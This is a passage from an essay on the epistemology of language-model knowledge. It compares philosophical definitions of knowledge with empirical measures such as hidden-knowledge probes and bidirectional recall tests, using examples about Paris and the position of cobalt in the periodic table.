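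A dispositionalist can agree about Kate, because panic is a good example of an excusing condition. Juliet is a harder case, because no passing condition explains how she treats her students. Rose and Schaffer suspected that disapproval of Juliet was affecting people's answers, so they replaced her with an absent-minded professor who thinks on reflection that it is Saturday but behaves as if it were Wednesday. The share of people who attributed knowledge fell from 76% to 51%, and the largest group denied both knowledge and belief. Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2012) ran four more studies in *God Knows (But does God Believe?)* and concluded that philosophers should not take for granted that knowledge entails belief.

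The surveys show how some English speakers use "know" and "believe", and neither side has shown that one usage is correct. But if knowledge is a capacity, a model that is only an in-between believer could still know the fact.

### Being guided by a fact

On John Hyman's related view, as Dougherty (2025) describes it in *Hyman, Ryle, and the Unity of Knowledge*, to know P is to have the ability to be guided by the fact that P. A driver who knows that a bridge is closed can take the closure into account when she chooses a route. Hetherington, in *Knowledge as Potential for Action*, defends the similar claim that all knowledge of truths is knowing how to do something.

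Hyman's account can exclude lucky truths without a separate condition. Someone who acts on a rumour that happens to be right is guided by the rumour, not by the fact. A fact can guide someone who learns it from a textbook, because the book's contents result from what chemists found. By the same reasoning, the position of cobalt guides the model that learned it from textbooks, but not the one that learned it from a copied guess.

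A model that produces a fact only under certain prompts is a less clear case. Every ability needs suitable conditions. A pianist can play even when there is no piano in the room, but we wouldn't say a child can play if she manages it only when a teacher moves her fingers. Whether the model knows the fact depends on how much the prompt supplies. If the prompt contains the answer, a correct output shows only that the model can copy. An instruction to reason in writing is more like providing a piano, because every fact in the reasoning has to come from the model's weights.

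Many prompts fall between these two. A paragraph about the iron and steel industry might bring "cobalt" to the top of the list without containing the word. The judge can test for this by keeping the paragraph and changing the question to one whose answer is chromium. If the model still outputs "cobalt", the paragraph produced the answer.

The judge also has to ask in which circumstances the model can use the fact. A model that finds cobalt only when a user tells it to list the elements cannot be guided by the fact when it checks a chart without that instruction. On Hyman's view, one could say that it knows the fact in some circumstances and not in others. This is similar to an in-between belief, but the standard is lower, because the model only has to be able to use the fact, not use it regularly.

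An account of knowledge based on ability also has to separate what a model knows from what it could find out. Someone planning seats for 112 people cannot use the fact that 112 is not divisible by 3 until they have worked it out.

### What researchers measure when they measure knowledge

Many researchers have said that a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". This treats knowledge as true belief and sets a low standard for belief, since the same model may answer "Hamburg" when the sentence is worded differently. Fierro and colleagues took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and worked out what each would demand of a language model, assuming that P is true:

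- *True belief*: the model is confident of P and of everything that follows from P, and of nothing that contradicts P.
- *Justified true belief*: the model is confident of P, and someone can find a rationale for its answer.
- *Knowledge as basic*: P is in the model's store of known facts, if it has such a store.
- *Intellectual virtue*: the model is confident of P, and only an aim at the truth led it there.
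- *Successful prediction*: the model probably believes P, along with the consequences of P that are relevant.

They then asked Llama 3 8B whether platypuses are mammals. It answered that they are, and that they have fur. It also answered that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore fails the standard of true belief. It passes the standard of successful prediction, because its answers about mammals are nearly always right, and the standard of justified true belief, because it gave a sound explanation when asked to reason step by step.

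The strict standard looks too strict here, since many people who would say that mammals don't lay eggs still know what a platypus is. The explanation is also weak evidence of justification, because a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

In their survey of 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists, 62% of the philosophers agreed with the definition based on virtue, more than agreed with any other. That definition is also among the hardest to test in a network. When asked whether language models currently know anything, 54% of the philosophers and 31% of the computer scientists said no.

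Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, look for facts that a model has but does not state. They collect correct and incorrect answers to a question, score each one, and define the model's knowledge as

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the incorrect one) / (all such pairs).

The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability it gives to an answer, or from inside the model, in this case from a classifier that works like a truth probe. If the internal score gives a higher K than the output score, the model is said to have hidden knowledge.

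One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones. The probabilities ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one in three of the eight possible pairs, so K was 0.375. The classifier did so in all eight.

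K averaged 40% higher with the classifier than with the best output-based score, across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 9% of questions, the classifier scored the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

This measure treats knowledge as true belief and does not test what follows from that belief. As Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge, it does not check whether a model that ranks Paris first as the capital of France also knows that Paris is in France. It also does not check where the answer came from. On Hyman's view, a model does not know a fact that never affects what it does, and in those 9% of cases the information guided the researchers who read the classifier's output. When they let the classifier choose among the 1,000 answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%, so the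 model and the classifier together can be guided by some facts that the model alone does not use.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) judges what a model knows from its answers, without looking inside it. The study took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked 13 models about each one in several ways, eight times per question. The paper counts a model as *encoding* a fact if it usually gets the fact right in at least one of two tasks that include the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears. It counts the model as *knowing* the fact if the model usually answers all four questions correctly without the passage, two in the direction of the text and two in reverse.

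The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. When models reasoned, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but did not know directly. They were worse at answering reverse questions than direct ones, but no worse at picking the right answer to a reverse question from a list.

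Calderon and colleagues also assume that knowledge is true belief, but they require a model to get a fact right even when the question is reworded or reversed. Their terms nearly reverse Ryle's. They call getting a fact right in one helpful context "encoding", which is a capacity, and getting it right in every context "knowing", which is closer to a tendency. A model that "knows" in their sense has much of what Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel would call belief. They find that frontier models encode nearly everything but fail to recall much of it, which in Ryle's terms could mean that these models know a great deal that they only half believe.

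They also leave out replies in which a model declines to answer. A model that says "I'm not sure" seven times and gives the right answer once would get a perfect grade on that question. Such replies were rare in the study, so leaving them out hardly affects its results, but anyone testing a model that declines more often should count them.

None of these measures tests whether a model was justified in giving its answer. *The Polite Liar* (2025) makes this its main question. It denies that language models have beliefs and proposes assessing their statements as claims to knowledge. A model that tells a customer a package will arrive on Tuesday, without access to tracking data, has made an unjustified claim even if the package arrives then. One can apply this standard without denying that models have beliefs, and it identifies claims that are true only by luck, which the other measures miss.

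### Paris and cobalt under the different standards

The Paris example uses the imaginary model that did well on all five conditions for belief*. The cobalt example uses the one that could go from manganese to cobalt immediately but could seldom go back without written reasoning.

| Standard | Paris is the capital of France | Cobalt is two places to the right of manganese |
|---|---|---|
| True belief with every consequence | Not known, since it missed 7 plain consequences in 100 | Not known |
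| True belief with relevant consequences | Known | Known for a quiz that counts rightwards, not for checking charts |
| Justified true belief | Known, given the usual sources | Depends on whether the model believes it, and on its source |
| Ability to be guided by the fact | Known | Known when the model has room to reason |
| Ranking of answers (Gekhman and colleagues) | Probably a perfect score | Possibly a perfect score, since the measure covers one direction |
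| Recall in both directions (Calderon and colleagues) | Known directly, if the model also names France when asked which country Paris is the capital of | Known only with reasoning |

The last conclusion about cobalt needs a qualification, because the test for encoding starts from a passage that states the fact, and hardly anyone has written that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese. Without such a passage, a model that finds the answer by listing the elements would fall under what Calderon and colleagues call inference without encoding. They consider this the less reliable way to get a right answer, because it includes educated guesses.

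Listing the elements is not a guess, however, because their order appears in many reliable texts. A model that counts along the list would have given a different answer if the order had been different, whereas a model that had memorised "cobalt" from a single web page would have given the same answer regardless. On any standard that excludes luck, the model that has to work out cobalt's position can have a better claim to know it than the model that stored it.
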